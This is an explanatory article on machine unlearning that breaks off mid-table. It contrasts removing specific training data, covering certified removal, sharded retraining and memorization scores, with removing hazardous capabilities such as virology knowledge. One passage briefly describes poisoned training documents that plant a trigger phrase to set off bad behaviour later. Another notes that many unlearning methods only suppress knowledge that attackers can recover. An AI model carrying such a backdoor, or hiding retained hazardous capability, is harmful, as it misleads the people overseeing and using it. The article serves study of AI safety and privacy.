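# Machine Unlearning: Removing Training Data Versus Removing Knowledge or Capabilities

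## Two requests that share the name "unlearning"

Machine unlearning is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to make a trained model lose something it acquired in training. It began as a response to a privacy problem. A company can delete a person's record on request, but deleting it doesn't change a model already trained on that record. Since about 2023, the term has also covered attempts to remove dangerous knowledge, such as how to alter a pathogen, from the large language models behind chatbots. The two requests have different criteria for success, because one is to remove the influence of particular training data and the other is to remove knowledge or a capability.

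### How text ends up in a model

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. Billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, determine how it calculates those probabilities. Training starts with random parameters. A program feeds the model passages from web pages, books, papers and computer code, compares the model's probabilities with the word that actually follows, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that word more likely. It repeats this with batch after batch of passages, through trillions of words.

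Deleting a row from a database leaves the other rows unchanged, but a training document isn't stored in any one place in a model's parameters. Training on it changes a vast number of parameters by tiny amounts, and every other document changes the same parameters. Nobody can simply subtract one document's changes afterwards, because the size and direction of each training step depend on where the earlier steps left the parameters. Leaving out one early document would have slightly changed every later step. In *Machine Unlearning*, a survey of the field, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) call it "relatively meaningless" to delete only the raw data from the back-end database, since the model still holds the patterns it learned from them.

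Some simpler models do allow subtraction, and the field started with them. *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (Cao and Yang, 2015), which coined the term, studied systems such as Zozzle, which detects malicious JavaScript. Zozzle uses a naive Bayes classifier, which is built from counts. To estimate how often malicious programs have a certain feature, it divides the number of malicious samples with the feature, N(F,L), by the number of all malicious samples, N(L). To forget one malicious sample that had the feature, the operator changes the fraction to (N(F,L) − 1) / (N(L) − 1). The result is identical to that of retraining, but it took under a second, while retraining took more than a day.

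Cao and Yang also proposed a method for models that learn step by step, which removes the sample and resumes training from the old end state. They argued that this matches retraining, but their argument requires training to settle at a point that a fresh run could also have reached. Developers usually stop training a large language model after a planned amount of text, whether or not it has settled, so the argument does not carry over. The remaining option is to train a new model from scratch without the document, which *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes as often prohibitively expensive at today's scale.

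### A phone number and a virus

Suppose a village choir's contact page is the only page that lists the secretary's mobile number, and a web crawler adds it to a training corpus. A model trained on that corpus can memorize the number. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to print hundreds of verbatim sequences from its training data, including names, phone numbers and email addresses. The attack worked even though each sequence appeared in only one training document.

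Gizmodo (2026) reported a real case of this complaint, in which a software developer in Israel started getting customer-service calls after Google's Gemini gave out his number. The article presumes that the number came from training data. That may be wrong in any given case, since a chatbot with web search can read a number off a live page, and no change to the parameters would stop it. More generally, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) notes that search indexes, caches and stored conversations can bring information back after a model is updated. The choir secretary example assumes that the number is stored only in the parameters.

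Her request specifies a *forget set*, the exact list of training examples whose influence someone wants removed. Here it contains only the choir's page. The *retain set* is the rest of the training data. Training from scratch on the retain set alone would produce a model never trained on the page, called the *retrained reference*. *Data removal* means making the existing model match the retrained reference, exactly or nearly. If D is the full training data and F is the forget set, the target is the model that Train(D \ F) would produce.

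This target does not depend on whether answers are right. Cao and Yang count forgetting as complete when the updated system and a retrained one give the same predictions, including the same wrong ones. The target also varies slightly from one retraining run to the next, because the parameters start at random values and the documents come in random order. Formal guarantees therefore compare probability distributions over models.

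Thousands of papers describe how a class of viruses infects human cells, including which surface proteins bind to which receptors, how the virus gets through the membrane, and what changes its range of hosts. Textbooks, review articles and lecture notes mostly repeat the same information. A developer who fears that this knowledge could help someone build a weapon wants a model that cannot explain how these viruses enter cells. The developer has no list of documents to remove and does not especially want one. A model that could work out the mechanism from general cell biology, without training on any virology papers, would be just as worrying.

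*Capability removal* means making a model unable to supply some knowledge or perform some skill, whatever data taught it. Somebody has to decide where the unwanted knowledge ends, which can't be determined from the training data. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, ask whether a model that must not help with bombs should lose only the step-by-step instructions or the relevant chemistry too. This decision is hardest for dual-use knowledge, which has both legitimate and harmful uses and is common in virology.

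*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) draws the line by sorting biology knowledge into levels of hazard. General facts, such as what mitochondria do, should stay. The most hazardous information, such as a recipe for smallpox, is too dangerous to put in a public test. The benchmark therefore covers the level between, which includes expert-level virology and the reconstruction of viruses from genetic sequences, on the reasoning that a model without this precursor knowledge will also lack most of what builds on it. It consists of 4,157 four-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. An unlearning method does well if it lowers accuracy on these questions while preserving scores on general tests. Guessing gets 25%, so that is roughly the floor for every model, whatever its training data.

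A low quiz score is only a proxy for removal, since a model may fail the quiz and still hold the knowledge in a recoverable form. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives a stricter standard, which is that restoring the capability should take about as much further training as creating it in a model that never developed it. The comparison model must lack the skill, but it doesn't matter which documents it has read.

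Capability removal could also be defined by retraining. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) sketch such a definition in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*. The target is the model one would get by retraining without any of the training examples that express a behaviour. The forget set may be only a sample of these examples, which explains why a method that deletes only the listed ones will fall short. But the researchers concede that in practice nobody may be able to specify the complete set, and that for some general abilities, such as detecting edges in images, no natural set exists. The definition also has a problem for safety. If the model retrained without every virology paper could still reason its way to the mechanism, a developer who matched it perfectly would have met the definition and kept the hazard. An absolute level of ability is a better measure of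 what the developer is worried about.

### Skills that come from the forget set

The model probably learned nothing from the choir's page except its contents, but models learn much more from some other forget sets. Yoon and colleagues describe a company that trains a model on worked mathematical solutions generated by a rival's model, without permission, and must later remove them. Even if the company taught its model to refuse every problem in that collection, the model would still be better at mathematics in general than if it had never trained on the solutions, and that improvement is also an influence of the forget set. A *derived capability* is a general skill or behaviour that a model gains from training on the forget set and that extends beyond the set's exact examples. Poisoned data can produce a more harmful kind. An attacker plants a few documents so that a trigger phrase later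 sets off bad behaviour, and the content of the documents hardly matters.

Data removal sometimes takes away a capability, depending on how much the retain set could have taught on its own. If the retrained reference would be worse at mathematics, a model that matches it must be worse too, even if its owner wants to keep the skill. The skill may stay if the reference would have learned the same mathematics from other sources.

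### How the word moved

The early uses of the term all involved specific records that someone could identify. Cao and Yang wrote with the European "right to be forgotten" in mind, under which Google had removed 171,183 links by October 2014. They also had other uses in mind, such as purging samples that an attacker had slipped into a malware detector's training data. In another example, a colleague of theirs lent his laptop to a friend who searched for the quiz show "Jeopardy!", and the colleague kept getting news about the show even after deleting the search.

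Privacy then became the main concern. According to Bogen and colleagues, experts from around 2016 proposed unlearning as a way to comply with the right to erasure in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, though people still dispute how far that right applies to trained models. Most methods from this period aimed to remove particular samples or facts.

Generative models changed what people wanted from unlearning research. A classifier picks from a fixed set of labels, so forgetting can only change which label it picks. A chatbot can write anything, so attention shifted from the model's training data to what it might output. By 2023 researchers were trying to erase harmful behaviours and knowledge of whole fictional universes, and in March 2024 Li and colleagues extended this work to knowledge useful for weapons. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim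 Report)* (2024) describes unlearning as a method first proposed for privacy and copyright, and now also for removing hazardous capabilities. Ideally, according to the report, the removal would survive attempts at extraction, questions in other languages and small amounts of further training, but existing methods often fall short.

Researchers have not yet agreed on separate names for the two requests. Triantafillou and colleagues would rename data removal "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for removing whole concepts and behaviours, while Yoon and colleagues would reserve "machine unlearning" for data removal and rename nearly everything else.

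### Removing and suppressing

Recent surveys make a different distinction, between removing something from a model and keeping it out of the model's output. *Output suppression* means making a model or system less likely to produce certain content, without any claim about what its parameters contain. Examples include training a model to answer "I don't know" and using a filter to check each reply before the user sees it.

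Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, sort methods by whether they are intended to remove the target or suppress it. They class gradient ascent as removal, because it runs the training step backwards on the forget set to make its text less likely. They class refusal training, training on deliberately wrong answers, and methods that scramble the model's internal signals when a forbidden topic comes up as suppression. They acknowledge a growing body of work finding that many methods intended for removal may in practice only suppress. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) grades results by the attacker they withstand. Behavioural suppression withstands someone who can only send ordinary prompts, while true forgetting would withstand someone with full access to the parameters, which the survey calls an open challenge for large language models. Xu and colleagues add that a change in the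 parameters is not by itself evidence of success, since the target may still be recoverable.

This distinction is independent of the one between documents and capabilities. Suppression can hide a phone number or a body of virology, and "removal" in a survey may refer to either. The ambiguity also affects the mathematics. Ren and colleagues define the goal of unlearning as an output distribution as close as possible to that of a model retrained without the forget set. They then infer that the unlearned model should reveal as little information about the forget set as possible. That inference is nearly right for the choir's page but wrong for a single virology paper. A model retrained without the paper would still reveal most of its content, because the same information appears elsewhere in the training data, so a model that revealed less would be further from the stated goal.

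### Two standards of success

Data removal concerns a model's distance from a reference model, whereas capability removal concerns how much the model can do. The two coincide when the forget set contains everything that supports the capability. The choir secretary's case comes close, because a model retrained without the only page that lists her number could produce it only by a lucky guess.

Removing one virology paper from a model at a publisher's request is very different from removing the model's knowledge of the virus. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that if a model has not memorized the examples to be removed, it is already close to a model retrained without them. Data removal then succeeds without any change to the model, which can still explain how the virus enters a cell.

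Suppose instead that the developer alters the parameters until the model answers virology questions no better than chance, and a little further training does not restore the knowledge. Capability removal has succeeded, but the publisher's retrained reference model would answer those questions well, so the altered model is further from that reference than the original was. The altered model might also still recite the paper's acknowledgements word for word, since a virology test would not cover them.

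## What mathematical removal guarantees promise

Data removal has an exact target, the retrained reference, so researchers can state it as a mathematical condition and, for some kinds of model, prove that a method meets it. *Certified removal* means proving that the updated model is statistically close to the retrained reference. Such a proof is the strongest evidence of data removal, but it follows directly from the definition that the proof also guarantees the model keeps any knowledge the retrained reference would have.

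### Exact and approximate unlearning

Because retraining is partly random, the definitions compare probabilities. With D again for the full training data and F for the forget set, let R be the retrained reference, and let M be the model that comes out of training on D and then applying the unlearning method. Let T be any set of possible models, for instance all those that print the choir secretary's number when a user asks for it. *Exact unlearning* requires that

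P(M ∈ T) = P(R ∈ T)

for every T, D and F, where P(M ∈ T) is the probability that M belongs to the set T. Since T can be any set at all, the condition covers the parameters and every behaviour that anyone could test.

*Approximate unlearning* allows two small errors, ε (epsilon) and δ (delta):

P(M ∈ T) ≤ e^ε · P(R ∈ T) + δ

P(R ∈ T) ≤ e^ε · P(M ∈ T) + δ

The upper inequality sets the maximum probability that the updated model has any given property, and the lower one sets the minimum. With ε = 0.1, the probabilities can differ by a factor of e^0.1, or about 1.105. The δ is a small extra allowance for cases where that factor fails. Setting both ε and δ to zero gives exact unlearning. For the secretary's number, P(R ∈ T) is practically zero, so with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, the maximum probability for the updated model is about 1 in 100,000.

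Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, were among the first to use this definition. They took its form from differential privacy, a standard that limits how much any single record can change the result of a computation. They also explained why it isn't enough for the parameters of M and R to be close. A linear model's tenth weight might be non-zero only if the tenth example was in the training data. A method that shrinks this weight almost to zero produces parameters very close to the reference, but anyone who reads the weight can still tell that the example was there.

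The choice of R differs across later definitions. Guo and colleagues use the output of the original training procedure. Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021), in *Remember What You Want to Forget*, train without F and then run the unlearning method with nothing to delete, so that R contains the same kind of added noise as M. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, allow any procedure that has no access to F. This makes proofs easier, but R may then be a somewhat damaged version of the model that plain retraining would produce.

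### Sharded training

Retraining from scratch always gives exact unlearning, and an operator can make it cheaper by arranging the system in advance so that only part of it needs retraining. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in a paper also titled *Machine Unlearning*, call their arrangement SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. It works as follows:

1. The operator splits the training data into S separate parts, called shards.
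2. A separate model trains on each shard and exchanges nothing with the others.
3. Within a shard, the operator adds the data in R slices, one after another, and saves the parameters before each new slice.
4. To classify an input, the S models vote.

To remove an example, the operator finds its shard and slice, loads the parameters saved just before that slice, and retrains that shard's model from there without the example. The other models never depended on the example, so the whole system has the same distribution as one trained without it. The voting rule must not depend on the training data, or it would need unlearning too.

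For a single request, sharding cuts retraining by a factor of S, the number of shards. Slicing cuts it by at most a further factor of 1.5 on average, because removing an example from an early slice still means repeating nearly all of the shard's training. Bourtoule and colleagues tested 20 shards of 50 slices each. The system was 4.63 times faster than full retraining for 8 requests on a dataset of shopping records, and 2.45 times faster for 18 requests on images of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. The results were much worse on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of photographs. The system was only 1.36 times faster for 39 requests, and the share of images with the right label among its top five guesses fell by 19.45 points, because each small model had too few examples of each class. In a test on a smaller dataset, starting every model from one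 already trained on public images reduced the accuracy loss to under a point, but the removal guarantee doesn't cover those public images.

The savings also disappear as requests pile up. If K requests arrive together and fall at random among N training examples, the expected number of examples to retrain on is

N · (1 − (1 − 1/S)^K) − K

With 20 shards and 60 requests, this is already about 95% of the data. Bourtoule and colleagues put the limit at roughly three requests per shard. They considered this enough in practice, because data on Google's right-to-be-forgotten requests suggested a rate of about one per million examples. An operator who can predict the requests can do better by grouping the likely deletions in a few shards.

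Removing one virology paper from such a system would take little compute and change at most one of the twenty models' votes. The other nineteen models learned from other virology papers and would vote as before. If the operator had to remove thousands of papers scattered at random across the shards, they would have to retrain every model.

### Certified removal for linear models

For simpler models, Guo and colleagues avoid retraining by calculating roughly where it would have ended. A linear classifier multiplies each feature of an input by a weight and decides by the total. Training looks for the list of weights, w, that minimizes

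L(w; D) = Σ ℓ(w·xᵢ, yᵢ) + (λn/2) · ‖w‖²

Here n is the number of examples, xᵢ holds the features of example i, yᵢ is its correct label, and the loss ℓ is the penalty for a poor prediction. The last term is the regularization, which penalizes large weights, and λ sets its strength. Because the loss is convex and the regularization is added to it, the graph of L is a bowl with a single lowest point, w*, where the gradient (the slope in every direction) is zero.

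Dropping the last example changes the bowl a little. At w* the new slope is −Δ, where Δ = λw* + ∇ℓ(w*·xₙ, yₙ) is the dropped example's own contribution and ∇ stands for the gradient. Newton's method uses the slope and the curvature at the current point to estimate where the new lowest point is:

w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ

H is the Hessian, a table of the curvatures of the loss on the remaining data. In least-squares regression the curvature is the same everywhere, so this one step lands exactly on the new lowest point and ε is zero. In logistic regression, which predicts probabilities, the curvature changes along the way. The step then ends slightly off the lowest point, where some gradient is left over. If every xᵢ has length at most 1, the length of this leftover gradient is at most

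4γC² / (λ²(n − 1))

where C is the largest gradient that one example's loss can have and γ limits how fast the curvature can change. For logistic regression C is 1 and γ is 1/4, so with λ = 0.1 and 10,001 examples the bound is 0.01.

Even a small leftover gradient can reveal the removed example through its direction. The operator therefore adds noise during the original training by including a term b·w in the loss, where b is a random vector. If the Newton step leaves a gradient u, the resulting weights are the exact solution for a slightly different noise vector, b − u. Someone who sees only the weights can't tell whether the noise vector was b or b − u as long as the two are about equally likely, which holds when the noise is much larger than u. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the (ε, δ) guarantee holds while the total leftover gradient stays below σε/c, where c = √(2 ln(1.5/δ)).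 At δ = 0.0001, c is about 4.4.

Every removal uses up part of this budget. The bound on the leftover gradient grows in proportion to the number of removals done one at a time, and roughly with the square of the number done in a single batch. Once the total passes the limit, the operator has to retrain with fresh noise. More noise allows more removals but lowers accuracy. In a test on scene photographs, Guo and colleagues could make over 10,000 removals at ε = 1 by accepting a drop in accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. Each removal took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for retraining.

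They also sorted handwritten 3s and 8s by how far removing each one would move the weights. Oddly shaped digits ranked highest and ordinary ones lowest. Presumably an ordinary 3 hardly matters because all the other 3s push the weights to the same place. Similarly, removing the choir's page would probably move the weights more than removing a typical virology paper.

### How many deletions a model can take

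A method could satisfy the definition and still leave a useless model. Sekhari and colleagues therefore define *deletion capacity* as the largest number of examples a method can remove while keeping the expected loss on new data within 0.01 of the best possible, no matter which examples people ask to remove.

Suppose there are n training examples and d parameters. A method that relies on differential privacy alone can delete on the order of n/√d examples. For convex losses that also satisfy some conditions on how fast they change, Sekhari and colleagues give a method that can delete at least

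c · n√ε / (d · ln(1/δ))^(1/4)

where the constant c depends on the loss. With a million examples and 10,000 parameters, and leaving out everything except n and d, this is 100,000 deletions instead of 10,000. The improvement comes from looking at which examples are leaving. Differential privacy has to hide every example under noise in advance, whereas a Newton step for the actual requests leaves an error of order (m/n)² for m deletions, and the noise has to hide only that. Huang and Canonne (2023), in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*, later worked out the exact capacity of the differential-privacy route.

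Sekhari and colleagues prove that for some problems, no method can delete more than a fixed fraction of the training data and keep the model accurate, even with access to all the remaining data. For example, suppose a model estimates how often a fair coin lands heads from a list of people's tosses. If many of the people who tossed heads withdraw their results, the estimate from the remaining tosses will be too low, even if the method removes the withdrawn results perfectly.

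Their method doesn't need the old training data, but it does need the deleted examples and a stored copy of the Hessian, which has d² entries, or 10^20 for a model with ten billion parameters. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) show in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* that unlearning without any stored information is sometimes impossible for methods that receive only the finished model and the forget set. Different datasets can produce the same model and yet require very different results after the same deletion. Suppose the "model" is the largest number in a dataset. The datasets {3, 7} and {6, 7} both give 7. After someone deletes the 7, the right answer is 3 for the first and 6 for the second, but the model alone doesn't show which dataset produced it. Radić and colleagues conclude that a model built for this kind of unlearning may have to retain more information about its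 training data than ordinary training keeps.

### The same parameters from different data

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that a publisher who asks for a paper's removal cannot get proof of it from the updated model's parameters, because the same parameters can arise with or without a given example.

Each training step averages the gradients of a small batch of examples and moves the parameters accordingly. Different batches can have almost the same average gradient. An operator with the full training log can therefore take each batch that contained the unwanted example and look for a replacement, without the example, that would have produced nearly the same step. Thudi and colleagues call this forging, and they managed it for standard models and datasets. The rewritten log is a plausible record of training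 without the example, within the small errors of ordinary computer arithmetic, and it ends in the parameters the operator already has. The operator could therefore claim to have removed the example without changing the model.

Some definitions count a model as unlearned if retraining without the deleted data could have produced its parameters. An operator can then claim success without changing the model. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only for an algorithm, and that an audit can only check whether the operator ran a particular one. Because the operator could forge a training log, they suggest verifiable computation, a set of techniques for proving that a program ran as stated.

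Thudi and colleagues write that their result invalidates all existing approximate methods. That seems too strong for certified methods, because the (ε, δ) definition compares two procedures over all their possible outcomes and so already concerns the algorithm more than any single model. They grant that certified methods offer rigorous guarantees, and ask for evidence that the operator used one. Their argument does rule out determining from the finished model alone whether a removal took place.

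### Which assumptions hold for large language models

| Assumption | Where the proofs use it | Large language models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Convex loss | The Newton step of Guo and colleagues and the deletion capacity of Sekhari and colleagues | Fails, since the loss has many low points |
| A known forget set | Every method | Holds for the choir's page, fails for "whatever taught the model virology" |
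| A small forget set | The savings from sharding, the noise budget and the deletion capacity | Holds for the choir's page, fails for thousands of papers |
| Control of the original training | Shards and saved parameters, noise added in advance, stored statistics | Only the developer has it, and some of it only if planned before training |

The most serious limitation of the older proofs is that they assume convexity. Guo and colleagues work around this by freezing a neural network that someone else trained on public data and training only a linear classifier on its outputs. The scene-photograph result above used this setup, and its guarantee covers only the classifier's training data. The approach doesn't help with the secretary's number, which the language model learned during its main training.

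### Certificates for neural networks

Several groups have tried to prove guarantees for whole networks. Their approaches include approximate Newton updates and noisy forms of gradient descent, according to an overview by Ren and colleagues. Koloskova and colleagues say that most earlier proofs need conditions that real networks don't meet. These proofs require a smooth loss, which excludes many common network designs, and some also require a single best solution or constants that nobody can calculate for a complex network.

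Koloskova and colleagues drop these conditions. Their method first scales the original parameter vector down to length C₀ if it is longer. It then continues training for T steps on the retain set only. At each step, it clips the gradient to length at most C₁, updates the parameters, and adds Gaussian noise.

To see why this works, compare two runs of the procedure, one starting from the original model and the other from a model trained without F. After the shrinking, the two starting points are at most 2C₀ apart. Every later step uses only retained data, and the cap on the gradient limits how far a step can push the two runs away from each other. In older proofs, convexity and smoothness had this job. The noise gradually hides which starting point a run came from. In the simplest version, the noise in each step needs variance

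σ² = 9 ln(1/δ) / (ε²T) · (C₀ + C₁γT)²

where γ now stands for the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps.

More steps allow less noise per step if the learning rate shrinks along with them, but the noise accumulates. Over all T steps, its variance in each parameter is at least 9 ln(1/δ) · C₀²/ε². At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the standard deviation is at least about ten times C₀, the maximum length of the whole parameter vector. By this formula, the noise would be much larger than the original model's parameters. Koloskova and colleagues use a tighter calculation in practice, and they report that the method outperforms earlier ones. A developer can also repair the damage by training further on the retain set, which preserves the guarantee because it uses no forgotten data. But the more of this training a model needs, the less computation the method saves over retraining.

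The loss of accuracy is serious enough that a follow-up paper, *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026), focuses on it. The follow-up method builds on the same noisy training, and its guarantee again covers only how close the result is to the retained-data reference.

The theorem of Koloskova and colleagues puts no condition on the loss, so in principle it covers large language models. To apply it, however, a developer would need the original corpus and would have to add noise to billions of parameters without ruining the model. Yoon and colleagues describe exact unlearning as rarely attainable for large-scale models, and nobody appears to have published a certificate of even approximate unlearning for the main training data of a large language model.

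There is also some doubt about how much a certificate for a network covers. In *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) made very small changes to images from the forget set and looked for cases where an unlearned classifier still recognized the changed image but a retrained one didn't. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, this happened for over 7% of the forget set. They also prove that such disagreements can remain after certification. However, the probability in their proof contains the factor 2δ/(1 − e^(−ε)), which is about 0.0002 when ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001. The 7% therefore probably arises more because practical methods fall far short of a certificate this strict than because the definition has a gap.

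### Why a certificate keeps shared knowledge in place

Suppose the developer overcomes all these obstacles and certifies the removal of one virology paper. Let T be the set of models that can explain how the virus enters a cell, and let p be the probability that the retrained reference belongs to it. The lower inequality of the definition then reads p ≤ e^ε · P(M ∈ T) + δ, and rearranging it gives

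P(M ∈ T) ≥ e^(−ε) · (p − δ)

With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.00001 and p = 0.9, the right-hand side is about 0.81. So if nine out of ten retrained models could explain the mechanism, there is at least an 81% chance that the certified model can too.

The true minimum is higher still, because the upper inequality also applies to the set of models that cannot explain the mechanism. The reference model is in that set with probability 0.1, so the certified model is in it with probability at most 1.105 × 0.1 + 0.00001, or about 0.11. The certified model can therefore explain the mechanism with probability at least about 0.89.

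The same reasoning applies to single answers. Hsu and colleagues, who state the lower bound in their definition, note that the guarantee still holds after any further processing of the model, which includes asking it a question and recording its reply. If the retrained reference gives a correct explanation 90% of the time, counting the randomness in both training and the reply, the certified model must do so at least 89% of the time.

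Knowledge is *broadly supported* if a model would still learn it with any one document, or any few, missing from the training data. In that case p stays high when the paper is removed, so a certificate that the paper was removed also guarantees that the knowledge remains. A model that had completely lost the mechanism could not get a useful certificate, because its P(M ∈ T) would be zero and the inequality would then require δ to be at least 0.9.

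A certificate could support a claim of capability removal only if the forget set were broad enough to make p small. The ceiling would then apply, as it does for the secretary's number. But the mathematics does not determine p, so someone would have to measure it experimentally.

The calculation also depends on which reference the certificate uses. If R has gone through the same noisy procedure as M, p describes a noisier model, which may know less than one retrained without that procedure. A low p could then reflect general damage to the model, unrelated to virology.

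### From one document to ten thousand

Differential privacy limits the effect of each document on the original training to a factor of e^ε, so the developer can arguably answer a removal request by doing nothing. Guo and colleagues accept this as certified removal, reasoning that data the model never memorized does not need to be removed. Bourtoule and colleagues reject it because each document still has some small effect, and eliminating that effect would require an ε of zero, which would prevent the model from learning anything.

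Whoever is right about one document, the guarantee weakens with every further one. Removing a document can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of e^ε. Removing another can change it by e^ε again, so after k documents the factor is e^(kε), and the δ terms grow as well. Leaving δ out, this is what remains of a guarantee that starts at ε = 0.1:

| Documents removed (k) | kε | Largest factor, e^(kε) | If the reference has a skill with probability 0.9, the model has it with at least | If the reference has a skill with probability 0.01, the model has it with at most |
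| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.89 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.73 | 0.027 |
| 100 | 10 | about 22,000 | 0.00004 | no limit |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | about 10^434 | practically 0 | no limit |

At 10,000 documents, the inequalities hold for any two models, so they no longer guarantee that the model keeps the knowledge, and they don't guarantee that removal erases it. This is a worst case, and removing the documents could have very little effect if the remaining ones repeat their contents.

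A developer could aim for a smaller ε from the start, but accuracy drops quickly. Guo and colleagues trained an image classifier to support ten removals, so each example got a tenth of the total ε. At a total of about 0.1, the classifier recognized only 22.7% of house-number digits. Accuracy rose to 71.2% when they applied differential privacy only to the part of the network that extracts features and used their Newton method for the final layer. For 10,000 removals at the same total, each document's share would be 0.00001, and a network trained under that limit could presumably learn very little.

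Sharded training and plain retraining still give an exact guarantee of removal for 10,000 papers, but they require almost as much compute as full training. The resulting model has whatever knowledge of virology can be learned from the remaining documents.

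## Measuring what one document contributes to a model

Researchers measure what a document contributes to a model by comparing models trained with and without it. This comparison separates *example-specific memorization*, which is what a model can reproduce only because one particular example was in its training data, from broadly supported knowledge, which the model would have learned without that example.

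Looking at what a trained model writes isn't enough to measure what one document contributed. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) gives the example of a model that continues "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe". Those words may well be in its training data, but the name is such a common placeholder that the model would probably have produced it without them.

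### Training with an example and without it

The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman proposed a memorization score for classifiers in 2019. For a training example with features xᵢ and correct label yᵢ, it is

mem(i) = P(a model trained on D gives xᵢ the label yᵢ) − P(a model trained on D without i gives xᵢ the label yᵢ)

The second term is the success rate of the retrained reference when the forget set contains only that example. A score near 1 means the model gets the example right only if it was trained on it. A score near 0 usually means the other examples were enough for the model to get it right.

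Directly measuring what each example contributes to a model would take millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000 examples and a tolerance of about 0.1. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) needed far fewer runs because they trained each model on a random 70% of the data. Each image was missing from about 30% of the models, and its score was the difference in success rate between the models trained with it and those trained without it. They used the same 2,000 models to score every training image in ImageNet.

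About 32% of the images scored at least 0.3. High-scoring images were mostly unusual, ambiguous or mislabelled, while typical images scored near zero. Removing that 32% from the training data lowered accuracy on new images by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for a random 32%, so at least some of the memorization was useful. Feldman's explanation is that photographs have a long tail of rare types, and if the training data contains only one picture of a rare type, a model can recognize that type only by memorizing the picture.

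To test this, Feldman and Zhang measured *influence*, which is the same difference in success but on a separate test image. They found 1,462 test images, only 2.9% of the test set, on which at least one memorized training image changed the success rate by 15 points or more. For 1,298 of them, only one training image had an effect this large. The strongest influences nearly always came from near-duplicates or from photographs taken together.

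They also tested a shortcut relevant to certified removal, which is to retrain only the last layer of a network trained on all the data. On CIFAR-100, another set of small photographs, 18,099 images had memorization scores above 0.25 when they retrained the whole network, but only 38 did when they retrained just the last layer. Nearly all the memorization was in the lower layers, so removing an image from the last layer alone accomplishes little if the rest of the network trained on it.

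### The same score for text

*Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) measures a model's accuracy on a document as the share of the document's words (strictly, tokens) that the model predicts correctly from the words before them. The document's *counterfactual memorization* is the average accuracy of models trained with it minus the average accuracy of models trained without it. The researchers trained 400 small models on each of three text collections, giving each model a random quarter of about two million documents.

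Unusual text scored highest, such as tables, mixed languages and an announcement in capital letters (0.65). A news report about a suspended Texas student scored 0.28. A stock-market notice scored 0.04 because the collection had many near-copies with different company names. Among documents with near-duplicates, scores tended to fall as the number of duplicates rose (correlation −0.39).

Tests that check only whether a model can recite a text show the opposite trend, because more copies make recitation more likely. A widely copied press release can therefore be easy to extract and still have a counterfactual score near zero. The publisher could show that the model reproduces the text, but not that the publisher's own copy was responsible.

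These scores are an imperfect measure of the effect of a deletion, for two reasons. First, some of the hardest documents scored low because no model learned them, even when trained on them, so a low score isn't always a sign of broad support from other documents. Second, each model trained on only a quarter of the documents. If an article has exactly one near-duplicate, about three quarters of the models that lacked the article also lacked the duplicate, so the score mostly reflects the loss of both. Deleting the article from the full collection would leave the duplicate in place and have a smaller effect.

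Tiwari and colleagues offer a substitute that needs no retraining. They take the probability a model assigns to a passage's ending after its own beginning, and divide it by the average probability of the same ending after beginnings picked at random from the training data. They also retrained a small model without each of 50 passages in turn, and their measure had a correlation of 0.71 with the one based on retraining. When they applied their measure to the largest OPT and Llama models they tested, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that would count as memorized under older tests turned out to be statistically common. So did around 40% of the sequences in a benchmark where each occurs only once in the training data.

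This ratio picks out generic phrases, but it would probably miss well-known facts. The name of a virus's receptor is likely after a sentence about that virus and very unlikely after random text. So its ratio would be high even if thousands of papers gave the name and removing any one of them would change nothing.

### Estimating influence without retraining

An influence function estimates the with-and-without difference from one trained model. Imagine giving one document slightly more weight in training. The best parameters would shift a little, and so would the log-probability f that the model assigns to some answer. The influence of the document on the answer is the rate of that change:

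influence = −∇f · H⁻¹∇L

Here L is the document's loss, ∇ is again the gradient, and H is the Hessian from the Newton step of Guo and colleagues. The calculation is nearly the same as theirs. H⁻¹∇L gives the direction and size of the parameter shift, and multiplying by ∇f gives the shift's effect on the answer. Where many other documents strongly constrain the parameters, the curvature is high and the shift is small.

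The Hessian of a large language model is too big to compute, so researchers approximate it, for instance by treating the layers as independent. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, checked that the resulting influence estimates still had some predictive value. When they removed the highest-ranked documents from a model's fine-tuning data (a smaller dataset used to adapt a trained model) and retrained, accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number at random.

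They then ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on two models from Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as what year a certain library opened, and 40 simple math problems, such as finding the slope of a line through two points.

| | Factual questions | Mathematical questions |
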